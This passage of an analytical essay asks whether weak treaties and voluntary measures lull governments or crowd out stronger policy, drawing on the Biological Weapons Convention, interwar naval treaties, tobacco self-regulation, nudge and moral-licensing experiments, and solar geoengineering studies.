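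There are some signs that the convention made the West less watchful. American spending on biological defence was low through the 1970s and grew again only in the 1980s. Britain transferred its military microbiology laboratory at Porton Down to the public health service in 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk leak. But President Nixon had given up American germ weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention existed, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them. Much of the decline in American effort followed from that decision, and Britain was already looking for defence savings.

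The difficulty of detection explains more of the failure. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the building looks the same in a satellite photograph either way, so *q* in the formula was tiny. After 1979, American officials strongly suspected cheating but could not find out how large the programme was until a defector told them. This is the best evidence that belief in Soviet compliance was not the main obstacle. There is no obvious reason to think they would have known more without the convention, since Soviet military laboratories had been just as secret before 1972.

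The lack of inspections still mattered, because inspections might have raised *q* a little and because the convention did not reassure those who needed it. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well. The convention is a clear example of a weak agreement that failed to restrain a determined state, but only a moderately convincing example of false assurance. Some governments probably relaxed more than they should have, but nobody has shown that the convention caused most of this or that greater effort would have exposed the programme.

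### What verification adds

Defenders of arms control reply that a good treaty makes a government better informed. Wolfsthal argues that negotiators write verification rules on the assumption that the other side may cheat, so that the United States can detect a violation in time to protect itself. Bunn argues that agreements also help a government predict the size of a rival's forces, and that cuts made without an agreement are easier to misread. During the early Cold War, American planners who lacked such information imagined a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States built more weapons than it needed. Inspections can correct estimates of a threat that are too high as well as those that are too low.

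Wolfsthal's main example was New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He wrote in 2020 that Russia was in full compliance and that the information from inspections and data exchanges was irreplaceable. Three years later Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Dodge takes this as further proof that authoritarian states drop agreements when they become inconvenient, and complains that supporters of the treaty virtually ignored the violations. The American government, however, declared Russia in breach in January 2023 and announced countermeasures that June. In October, with more than two years left on the treaty, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress said the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both.

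Dodge's stronger example is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. The United States stopped nuclear tests in the 1990s and has kept to the treaty's terms even though the Senate rejected it. By her account, the country has since lost much of its skill in designing and making warheads, while Russia and China have kept theirs. If she is right about the skills, defence effort did fall in connection with an agreement. But presidents of both parties knowingly chose this restraint, and some had reasons other than trust in Moscow or Beijing, such as the belief that computer simulation and laboratory experiments could keep existing warheads reliable.

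Dodge traces a series of agreements that disappointed their supporters. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) had earlier used history similarly to attack the idea that American weapons programmes drive those of rivals. Such histories can show that forecasts were wrong, but they can't easily show that a treaty caused the neglect that followed, because they don't compare these periods with similar ones without a treaty. Lynn-Jones, by contrast, also tested the opposite hypothesis.

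The defenders' argument applies only to treaties with inspections, data exchanges and enough detail for somebody to recognise a breach. An agreement without these things may lower suspicion without providing any information, and Wolfsthal's case for New START does not support such an agreement. Ford and Wolfsthal are closer on this than their reputations suggest. Ford thinks arms control is often very valuable, and Wolfsthal thinks it would be folly to support it blindly.

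Dodge's practical proposals do not depend on her gloomier conclusions. She wants a "red team" to challenge the assumptions behind every American negotiation, and she wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations, with a response to each, before an agreement takes effect. She also wants less fuss when leaders sign. The Joint Chiefs asked for something similar in 1963, but they also wanted funding for their safeguards.

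## Interwar disarmament and the charge that it lulled the democracies

People who distrust arms control often point to the twenty years between the world wars. Britain, France and the United States signed one agreement after another while Germany and Japan armed, and the democracies entered the Second World War badly prepared. The American columnist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1943 that the disarmament movement had succeeded tragically well in disarming the nations that believed in it. The American diplomat George Kennan, quoted by Dodge, complained that such enthusiasms "distracted our gaze from the real things that were happening".

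Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, examined the American side of interwar disarmament. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, draws on Kaufman's book to argue that American shipbuilding fell behind Japan's between 1921 and 1938, and that this restraint may have tempted the Japanese navy into an unrestricted race. Costlow works at the same think tank as Dodge.

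Dodge also cites Winston Churchill, but Churchill's complaint in 1932 was nearly the opposite of the charge that disarmament lulled the democracies. He thought disarmament talks had made nations more suspicious and anxious by getting their leaders to study each other's weapons.

Dodge and Costlow also each concede a point that weakens their case. Dodge accepts that the democracies wanted to disarm anyway, because the First World War and later the Depression had exhausted them. Costlow's first lesson is that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made, while his fifth is that the 1922 naval treaty discouraged rearmament. Both lessons can be partly true, but the more the treaty ratified decisions already made, the less harm it can have done.

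### What the agreements required

By the end of 1921 the naval powers had more than 200 warships under construction, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the World Wars*. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened that year's Washington conference by naming the ships he proposed to scrap or stop building. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also stopped nearly all battleship building for ten years and banned new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) puts the built and planned tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

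The table compares this treaty with the main agreements that followed.

| Agreement | Main duty | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Keep within fixed tonnages of battleships and aircraft carriers | None, but large ships are easy to count | Largely kept until it expired in 1936 |
| Locarno, 1925 | Germany, France and Belgium respect their shared borders, and Germany keeps troops out of the Rhineland | Britain and Italy promise to help the victim | Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and nobody forced them out |
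| Kellogg–Briand Pact, 1928 | Renounce war as an instrument of national policy | None | Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 |
| London, 1930 | Britain, the United States and Japan also limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines | None, but members may build more if outsiders do | Largely kept until it expired in 1936 |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | Germany keeps its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's | None | Germany understated the size of its ships and renounced the agreement in 1939 |

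The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 were stronger than the Kellogg–Briand Pact because they set exact numerical limits. They had no inspectors, but governments mostly respected the limits, although some Japanese and Italian cruisers were too heavy. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934 before leaving. A second London treaty, in 1936, limited only the size of ships and guns, and Japan did not sign it.

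Two other efforts produced no agreement. A naval conference at Geneva in 1927 broke down over cruisers. The much larger disarmament conference that opened there in February 1932 failed because France insisted on having stronger forces than Germany, while Germany wanted near equality (Jacobson, 1984, *The Crisis in Arms Control*). Germany walked out in October 1933.

### British defence spending

In August 1919 the British cabinet adopted what became known as the Ten Year Rule, telling the armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The government had war debts and pensions to pay, and Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* quotes the prime minister, David Lloyd George, telling Parliament that month that only armaments offered room for considerable savings. Defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million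 in 1921–22. Britain had cut its military budget by three-quarters before the Washington treaty took effect.

Spending then dropped again and stayed fairly constant from 1922 to 1934, averaging £112 million a year, according to a Treasury answer in Hansard (1948), the official record of Parliament. The treaty contributed to this second drop by leading Britain to cancel four large battlecruisers, but a government committee under Sir Eric Geddes was also demanding cuts across the public services.

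Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, gave Parliament yearly figures for the later period (Hansard, 1934). They are in millions of pounds, and those for the last two years are estimates.

| Year | Army | Navy | Air | Total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–26 | 44.3 | 60.0 | 15.5 | 119.8 | Locarno |
| 1926–27 | 43.2 | 57.1 | 15.4 | 115.7 | Allied inspectors leave Germany |
| 1927–28 | 43.6 | 58.1 | 15.1 | 116.9 | Geneva naval conference fails |
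| 1928–29 | 40.8 | 57.1 | 16.1 | 114.0 | Kellogg–Briand Pact |
| 1929–30 | 40.9 | 56.0 | 16.9 | 113.7 | Wall Street crash |
| 1930–31 | 40.1 | 52.3 | 17.6 | 110.0 | London treaty |
| 1931–32 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 17.9 | 107.3 | Financial crisis; disarmament conference opens |
| 1932–33 | 36.0 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 103.2 | Hitler takes power |
| 1933–34 | 38.0 | 53.6 | 17.4 | 108.9 | Germany leaves the conference |
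| 1934–35 | 39.6 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 113.7 | Japan gives notice on the naval treaties |

Between 1925–26 and 1932–33, Britain's army budget fell by 19 per cent and its navy budget by 16 per cent, while the small air force's budget grew by 10 per cent. Consumer prices also fell by nearly a fifth, so the three budgets together bought roughly as much at the end as at the beginning. If the naval treaties had lulled Britain, one would expect the navy's budget to have fallen more than the army's, since no treaty limited the army's size. Locarno might have made an army for use in Europe look unnecessary, which weakens the comparison, but the Chiefs of Staff reported in 1926 that they did not size their forces to meet commitments on the Continent.

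The Ten Year Rule was a case of misplaced confidence that did not depend on any international agreement. Churchill proposed it in 1919. In 1928, as chancellor, he persuaded the cabinet to make it renew automatically, so the ten-year period never got shorter. The former prime minister Arthur Balfour objected that nobody could ever rule out war for the next ten years. In 1931 the head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, warned that the fleet could no longer protect British trade in a war, and attributed its decline to the rule and "the clamant need for economy".

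The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, seven weeks after the disarmament conference opened, but said the services should not take this as permission to spend freely. The budget began to rise the following year, while the conference was still sitting. *Grand Strategy*, Gibbs's volume of the official British history, dates the first report on how to repair the country's defences to the months just after Germany walked out, and the first public White Paper on rearmament to March 1935. Britain spent £968 million on defence in the four years after 1934, more than doubling its earlier yearly average. Hansard (1939) gives the estimate for 1938 alone as £369 million.

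### American shipbuilding

American naval spending fell from about $650 million in the 1921 fiscal year to about $330 million in 1923. Part of this drop was an intended effect of the Washington treaty, since the United States could safely scrap ships if Britain and Japan did too. Spending then stayed between about $310 million and $375 million a year for a decade, dipped below $300 million in 1934, and rose to about $670 million by 1939.

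The United States did not build as many ships as the treaties allowed. Congress did not authorise a navy of full treaty strength until March 1934, and according to Arms Control Wonk, American plans in 1936 still set 1942 as the target date for reaching it. Because the navy stayed below the treaty limits, those limits can't have been what kept it small. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London in 1930, later blamed "Congress and the President, supported by the public" for the shortfall. He was defending his own treaty, but the unused tonnage supports his account. The limits even gave supporters of a larger navy a target they could ask Congress to meet.

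The critics have better evidence on how the treaties affected planning. Costlow reports that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next treaty might oblige it to scrap. In Britain, the Admiralty thought it unwise to ask for more aircraft carriers while politicians were hoping for further reductions. In both countries, the prospect of an agreement delayed weapons. But a legislator who did not trust Japan at all could still vote to wait to avoid wasting money, so the delay was a drawback of negotiating rather than a clear case of false assurance.

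Signing declarations did not always make Americans relax. The Senate approved the Kellogg–Briand Pact in January 1929 by 85 votes to 1, and within weeks Congress authorised fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Congress also did not always use the freedom it gained when limits lapsed. The ban on fortifying Guam ended with the Washington treaty in 1936, but in 1939 the House of Representatives still refused $5 million to improve the island's harbour.

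The slow start did matter. Costlow quotes a warning in a Japanese government paper of September 1941 that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack soon. The naval historian John Maurer concludes that Britain and the United States blundered by trying to preserve the treaty system in the 1930s instead of treating its collapse as an alarm. However, nearly five years passed between the end of the treaties and Pearl Harbor, and Congress did not order its largest naval expansion until July 1940, after France fell.

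### Locarno and the Peace Ballot

Locarno provides better evidence of reduced vigilance than the naval treaties. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and given Allied inspectors wide access to check. The inspectors left in January 1927, a little over a year after Germany signed Locarno, although they had not finished their work and knew of violations. Philip Noel-Baker, a British disarmament campaigner whom Dodge quotes, admitted that nobody enforced inspection after 1925 because there was "no general will to enforce it". French troops also left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early.

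The effect on security before Hitler took power was probably modest, since Germany's secret rearmament in those years was small compared with what followed. It is hard to imagine Hitler admitting inspectors after 1933. The French were not entirely reassured, and in 1930 their parliament voted to fund the Maginot Line, a chain of fortresses along the German border.

In Britain, the best evidence of public confidence is the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll organised by supporters of the League of Nations. Volunteers going door to door in 1934 and 1935 collected answers from more than 11 million people. About 91 per cent wanted all countries to reduce their armaments by agreement, and 87 per cent wanted countries to use economic sanctions against an aggressor. Fifty-nine per cent supported stopping an aggressor by force if necessary, 20 per cent opposed it, and the rest gave no clear answer.

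Most people who took part in the ballot were willing to support a war against an aggressor, although critics often remember it as a vote for pacifism. If the participants made a mistake, it was to expect a great deal from a League that had no forces of its own and had failed to get Japan out of Manchuria. Volunteers and respondents were probably more sympathetic to the League than the average voter. The government continued to rearm, although the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, promised before the election that November that there would be "no great armaments". That promise suggests that public hopes for the League slowed rearmament somewhat.

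### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement

The strongest version of the charge concerns the naval agreement that Britain signed with Germany in June 1935 without French or Italian consent. In March Hitler had announced an air force and conscription, both of which Versailles prohibited. In April Britain, France and Italy had met at Stresa and jointly condemned such breaches. The June agreement let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, roughly four times what Versailles allowed. Germany could also have submarines, which Versailles had banned, up to 45 per cent of the British total and eventually up to parity.

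The agreement rewarded a government for breaking a treaty and told the French that Britain would make its own bargains. It did so in return for a promise that Britain could not verify. Dodge describes what happened when officials began to doubt that the battleship *Bismarck* would really displace the announced 35,000 tons. Thomas Phillips, the Admiralty's director of plans, replied that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". The ship's true displacement was 41,700 tons, and the Admiralty accepted this only after sinking it. (Dodge also accuses Germany of exceeding the Washington limits, but Germany never joined that treaty.)

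Defenders of the agreement reply that Germany would have built a fleet anyway. It commissioned its first new submarine eleven days after the signing, so it must have started work much earlier. The historian Joseph Maiolo, who studied the Admiralty's records, argues that British naval planners had sound reasons to want a limit. They faced Japan in the Pacific as well as Germany in the North Sea, and a German fleet of predictable size and conventional design would be easier to beat. When war began in 1939, Germany's surface fleet was still well below 35 per cent of Britain's, mainly because German shipyards could not build faster.

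Britain kept increasing its naval spending after signing. *Depression and Recession*, in The Naval Review, gives the navy's budget as £50.2 million in 1932 and £64.9 million in 1935. Trust in German figures may have affected the design of British battleships, which the Admiralty planned to keep within 35,000 tons, but there is little sign that it reduced their number.

The diplomatic damage is harder to dismiss. The agreement angered French leaders and weakened the common front with Italy, although Italy's invasion of Ethiopia that October would probably have destroyed the front anyway. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France had its own reasons for not acting alone, including an exaggerated estimate of German strength. The agreement made it more awkward for Britain to object to German rearmament, but Britain had little appetite for using force even before it.

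### Other reasons for unpreparedness

Britain lost about three-quarters of a million men in the First World War, and both the treaties and the small military budgets were partly a response to those deaths. This is a kind of selection effect, because countries that badly want to avoid war are likely both to sign peace agreements and to spend little on arms. Treaties and low spending would then occur together even if the agreements had no influence on spending.

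Money still limited British defence long after disarmament had ceased to be credible. Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes a review in December 1937 meant to keep five years of defence spending within what the Treasury thought the country could afford. By then the naval limits on tonnage had expired and the Geneva conference had long since ended. The Treasury feared that excessive borrowing would damage the economy Britain would need in a long war. Britain also had to defend an empire from the Caribbean to Hong Kong, and money spent on an army for Europe could not be spent on the fleet or Singapore.

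Many British politicians also thought that Versailles had been unfair and that Hitler would settle down once Germany had equal rights, a hope Dodge herself describes. They misjudged Hitler's aims, and that mistake did not depend on faith in any particular treaty. Gibbs attributes appeasement to a national attitude and notes that the Chiefs of Staff substantially supported it. Soldiers and sailors advised caution partly because they knew exactly how weak the forces were.

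### Without the treaties

The critics' case depends on what the democracies would otherwise have built. Costlow's own evidence suggests that they might not have built much. Britain was already cutting its navy, and Congress wanted to balance the budget. Japan had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight cruisers, but its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was no chance of building it and he would like to scrap the plan. Katō also found the treaty useful because it restrained the United States, whose shipyards could easily have outbuilt Japan's.

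Whether the treaty favoured Japan therefore depends on what Congress would have done without it. If Congress had paid for the whole American programme, Japan would have fallen much further behind. If Congress had cut the programme anyway, as seems more likely, the United States gained Japanese cuts by giving up ships it was not going to finish. The ban on fortifications was a more definite concession to Japan, because it made American operations in the western Pacific very difficult. Yet the treaty let Britain fortify Singapore, and successive British governments still delayed the base there.

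Historians remain divided over the naval treaties. Christopher Hall argues that they controlled competition in the most powerful weapons of the time and helped leadership of the West pass peacefully from Britain to the United States. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) recommended them as a model for the end of the Cold War. But Costlow notes that the powers shifted their efforts to cruisers, and Japan soon led the world in designing them. Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that is part of a political settlement from arms control that only sets technical limits. The 1922 treaty came with agreements on China and the Pacific islands. When Japan abandoned that settlement in the 1930s, ship ratios alone could not restrain it.

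### How far the charge holds

The record gives fair support to the first of the three links in a claim of false assurance, that people placed too much confidence in an agreement. Many people trusted the League and Locarno more than either deserved, and the Admiralty trusted German tonnage figures too much. Excessive confidence in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 is much harder to show, because Japan largely kept to their limits while they lasted.

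The evidence for the second link is patchy. The early end to inspections in Germany is the clearest change in conduct. The delays to carriers and other warships also count, though they came more from hope of future treaties than from trust in existing ones. But the largest British cuts came before any of the agreements, and British rearmament began while the disarmament conference was still in session. Lynn-Jones similarly found that Cold War spending did not follow the pattern the lulling argument predicts.

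Nobody has established the third link, that the agreements did more harm than good. The Kellogg–Briand Pact offered next to no protection, so almost any harm it did would have been a net loss, but there is little evidence that it changed military plans. A critic of the Washington and London naval treaties would have to show that the delays harmed the democracies more than Japan's building fewer battleships helped them. The 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement is the most likely to have done net harm, mostly by dividing Britain from France rather than by making the British feel safe.

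## Whether weak measures crowd out stronger ones

Critics of the interwar treaties mostly compared them with having no treaties. A weak agreement can also do harm by taking the place of a stronger one, even if nobody takes more risk or lowers their guard. A pledge that does a little good can still leave people worse off if it ends the demand for a law that would have done much more.

A weak measure could crowd out a stronger one if the public thinks somebody is already dealing with the problem and loses interest. Campaigners and legislators also have limited time and money, so working on a weak measure leaves them less for a strong one. Companies that expect a strict law may also offer something milder to forestall it, which economists call pre-emptive self-regulation.

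American cigarette makers tried to head off stronger rules with a code of their own in 1964. In January the Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and in April the companies announced an advertising code with fines of up to $100,000. In June the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule that packets and advertisements must warn of death from cancer. Congress overrode the commission in 1965 with a law that required only a mild warning on packets and barred the commission from requiring any warning in advertisements until 1969. It isn't clear how much the code contributed to this, since tobacco-growing states had plenty of influence in Congress without it. But the weak law blocked a stronger rule, regardless of what the public believed about either.

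### A model of pre-emption

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled when companies can prevent regulation by cleaning up voluntarily. In their model, companies first decide how much to clean up. Consumers then decide whether to organise politically. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Because organising is expensive, companies can sometimes prevent it by voluntarily cleaning up much less than the government would have required.

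Suppose campaigners value a strict rule at 10 and put the effort of winning it at 4. Without any voluntary step, they campaign for the rule and gain a net 6. If companies offer a voluntary step that campaigners believe is worth 7, the strict rule would add only 3. That is less than the effort of winning it, so they stop campaigning. Any step they value at more than 6 would have the same effect.

| Believed value of the step | Real value | Gain they expect from the strict rule | Do they fight for it? | What they end up with |
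|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | – | 10 | Yes | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | No | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | No | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | Yes | 10 − 4 = 6 |

If the step is really worth only 2, society has lost 8 in protection. The campaigners have saved the 4 they would have spent, so their net loss is 4.

The damage in this example comes entirely from the mistaken belief. Well-informed campaigners accept an offer only if it leaves them at least as well off as a fight would, and companies make one only if it costs them less than the rule. Both sides can therefore gain from self-regulation that everyone understands, partly because neither has to pay for lobbying. But this assumes that the campaigners speak for everyone the rule would protect. If the strict rule is worth another 20 to people who don't campaign, those people may lose a great deal when the campaigners settle.

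Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. Companies cut their releases more where the threat of regulation had grown, as measured by growth in conservation group membership. Voluntary action can therefore produce real cuts, but the result does not show that these cuts prevented any laws.

Other voluntary programmes have achieved less. The American chemical industry adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that companies in the programme had improved their environmental record more slowly than companies outside it. The code then had no real penalties for members that ignored it. It also failed to stop Congress from passing a much stricter clean air law in 1990.

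A later model suggests that self-regulation may postpone laws as well as prevent them. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Cigarette advertising in the United States fits the model quite well. Congress banned it from radio and television, but the ban took effect only in January 1971, almost seven years after the industry announced its code.

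### Voters, activists and officials

The model assumes that people demand less regulation when companies act first. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this assumption for environmental regulation in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Audubon, an American bird conservation society, helped recruit the activists. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation.

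The activists and officials responded too, which is striking because one might expect them to recognise a token gesture. But people in an experiment give their opinion of a programme almost as soon as they hear about it, whereas a real campaign group has months to find out whether a company is keeping its word, and may get help from journalists or the company's rivals.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. This may be reasonable, since an industry-wide programme deals with more of the pollution and leaves no holdouts for a law to regulate. It also gives an industry good reason to get all its members to sign, even if it has to weaken the text to bring in the last of them, because a single prominent refusal could sustain demand for a law.

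*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private rules change what voters want from government, and that any benefits of self-regulation depend on companies making a genuine effort. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues show that crowding out can happen, but not that it leaves people worse off, because they can't determine whether a given programme is genuine.

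### Nudges and carbon taxes

A nudge is a small change in how people face a choice, such as signing them up for a pension unless they opt out. Some economists worried that governments would use nudges instead of more effective but less popular policies. Richard Thaler, who did much to make nudges famous, complained in 2017 that the only evidence anyone cited for this was a newspaper opinion piece. *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* describes how David Hagmann and Emily Ho read his complaint and designed a test with George Loewenstein, who had co-written the opinion piece.

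American participants imagined being policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in a renewable energy plan by default, and could pick both. Later experiments asked everyone about both policies but varied the order. The table gives the main comparisons.

| Comparison | People | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
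|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green nudge, stressing the tax's cost | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Pension nudge, stressing the tax's cost | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Changed order | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Changed order, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Neither repeat was statistically significant on its own, but all the results were in the same direction. The pension nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, which suggests that people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. When the researchers paired the pension nudge with higher social security contributions, support for the contributions fell from 59 to 41 per cent. Support for the carbon tax fell by 17 points even among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs that involved public policy.

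The last experiment comes closest to isolating false assurance. Support for the tax was 70 per cent among people who considered it first and 60 per cent among those who considered the nudge first. A third group also considered the nudge first, but read that its total effect would be small because most carbon emissions come from other sources. In this group, 72 per cent supported the tax. They rated the nudge's effectiveness at 2.4 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among people without this information, but 79 per cent still favoured it, compared with 82 per cent. Telling people how little the nudge would do seems to have removed the crowding out without turning them against the nudge.

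This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine weak and strong measures, but it may be harder to reproduce in politics. The researchers controlled what participants read and presented no opposing arguments. A government that has just signed an agreement, or a company that has just made a pledge, has little reason to publicize how small the effect will be. The choices were also hypothetical, so no participant had to pay the tax.

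Surveys of this kind can't show whether weak measures use up campaigners' and legislators' time, because respondents can support a second policy without giving anything up. That effect could be large in a busy legislature, but detecting it would require records of what legislators worked on.

### Good deeds and moral licensing

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government ran a campaign called *setsuden*, asking people to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, then at Stanford University, surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. Half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The others read a description without a checklist or read nothing about the campaign (Scientific American, *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*). People who filled in the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely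 to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop did not depend on their political views (Stanford News, 2017).

The checklist only reminded people of savings they had made years earlier, but this was enough to make a tax seem less necessary. Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), covers experiments with more than 14,000 participants and attributes the effect to a belief that there had been enough progress. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports a similar result from agriculture, where researchers prompted people to think about cheap ways to cut emissions before asking them about national policy.

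Psychologists offer another explanation, moral licensing, in which someone who has done one good act feels free to omit another. A person may feel that he has done his share by recycling even if he knows it makes little difference, whereas false assurance involves thinking the problem is solved. In a 2013 field study of an American apartment complex, Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues sent residents weekly feedback on their water use. Residents used about 6 per cent less water but nearly 6 per cent more electricity than a comparison group.

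Moral licensing may be weaker than early evidence suggested. A 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies by Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as small to medium. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the published studies may overstate the effect. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the literature in 2019 to correct for this. One method reduced the estimate to 0.18 and another to about zero.

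Direct replications have mostly been disappointing. In a well-known 2009 experiment, people who wrote about themselves using flattering words later gave less to charity. Blanken and colleagues failed to reproduce findings from that study in three attempts, the last with 940 people. In another well-known study, people who bought green products in a simulated shop were more likely to cheat afterwards. Jan Urban and colleagues could not reproduce that result in three attempts.

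Amanda Rotella and colleagues may have explained why the results vary so much. They pooled 111 experiments with 21,770 participants and found an overall effect of 0.18. The effect was 0.61 when someone could observe the good deed and 0.14 when nobody could. If this is right, moral licensing has more to do with reputation than with a clear conscience. Signing an agreement is a public act, so the effect could be relevant to governments that join human rights treaties for the credit. However, the experiments tested individuals, so the result may not apply to governments.

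### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. On the whole, experiments don't support the fear that talking about it weakens efforts to cut emissions.

Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, gave a nationally representative sample in Britain a short introduction to geoengineering and found no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found that Americans who learned about geoengineering were more likely to support a national carbon tax, the reverse of crowding out. But Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, found that some descriptions of geoengineering reduced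 support for cutting emissions, among conservatives and others alike.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, thought inconsistent methods might explain the disagreement. They ran an experiment with 2,284 Americans and hid its purpose by mixing climate change with topics such as abortion and gene editing. Some participants read about solar geoengineering, some about ordinary ways to cut emissions and some about racism. All could then give money they had earned in the study to charity. Among those who read about geoengineering, 15.4 per cent gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.8 per cent of those who read nothing about the climate. Average support for a carbon tax on a five-point scale was 3.71 in the first group and 3.80 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

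They also tested which effect sizes their data could rule out. Any change in the share of people donating was probably smaller than 5 percentage points, and any change in support for the tax was probably smaller than 0.21 points on the scale. These limits are fairly tight, although a shift of that size could still matter in a close vote. The sample was better educated and more liberal than the country's population.

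In the largest study, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner bought Facebook advertisements for a big American environmental group and showed them to about 340,000 users. Some advertisements mentioned geoengineering and others only cutting emissions. Balanced descriptions of geoengineering made little difference to how many people liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. The researchers acknowledge that liking a page is a very small commitment. But in an earlier German experiment, about 650 participants could spend their own money on offsetting emissions, and those who had read about geoengineering spent more.

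Geoengineering may fail to crowd out other policies because it frightens people. Those who hear that scientists are considering dimming the sun may well conclude that climate change is worse than they thought. The default energy plan in the nudge experiments, by contrast, seemed cheap, painless and about as effective as the tax. A weak agreement usually looks more like the energy plan, because its signing is presented as good news.

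The design of the studies may matter too. In one of the nudge experiments, support for the tax fell only when people could choose the green nudge. People who read about the nudge but could not choose it supported the tax as much as people who read about pensions. Most geoengineering studies tell people about the technology without letting them choose it, so they might miss a similar effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* reports no crowding out either, in a group experiment where participants could deploy geoengineering.

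### When a weak step leads to a stronger one

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of a weak agreement that led to a strong one. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their production and use of the main ones by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to phase these chemicals out entirely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996.

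The Vienna Convention may have had little to do with this. British scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the signing, and chemical companies made progress on substitutes. But governments had agreed at Vienna to work towards binding limits, if possible by 1987, so negotiations were already under way when the news arrived. The convention itself contained no limits, so it would have been hard to mistake for a solution.

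An earlier partial measure may have helped as well. The United States had banned most aerosol sprays containing these chemicals in 1978, while many other countries had not. American producers resisted further national rules for years, but in 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits, which would also bind foreign competitors. A company that has already paid to meet a standard can gain from a law that makes its rivals pay too, whereas a pledge that costs its members nothing gives them no such reason to want a law.

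Individuals can also become more supportive after a small step. Gao (2019) found that people who adopted low-carbon technology came to view action on climate change more favourably, the opposite of what moral licensing predicts. One difference from Werfel's study is that these people had made a new change, while his respondents ticked off things they had done years before.

Whether a weak measure leads to a stronger one probably depends most on whether people think it is enough. Werfel's respondents seem to have thought that savings at home had already achieved a good deal, while nobody at Vienna could have thought that of the agreement there. Raimi (2021) advises presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*. An agreement can do this by setting a date for the next negotiation, or by stating a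 target and admitting that its own measures fall short of it. It can do the opposite by banning stricter rules, as the American cigarette law did.

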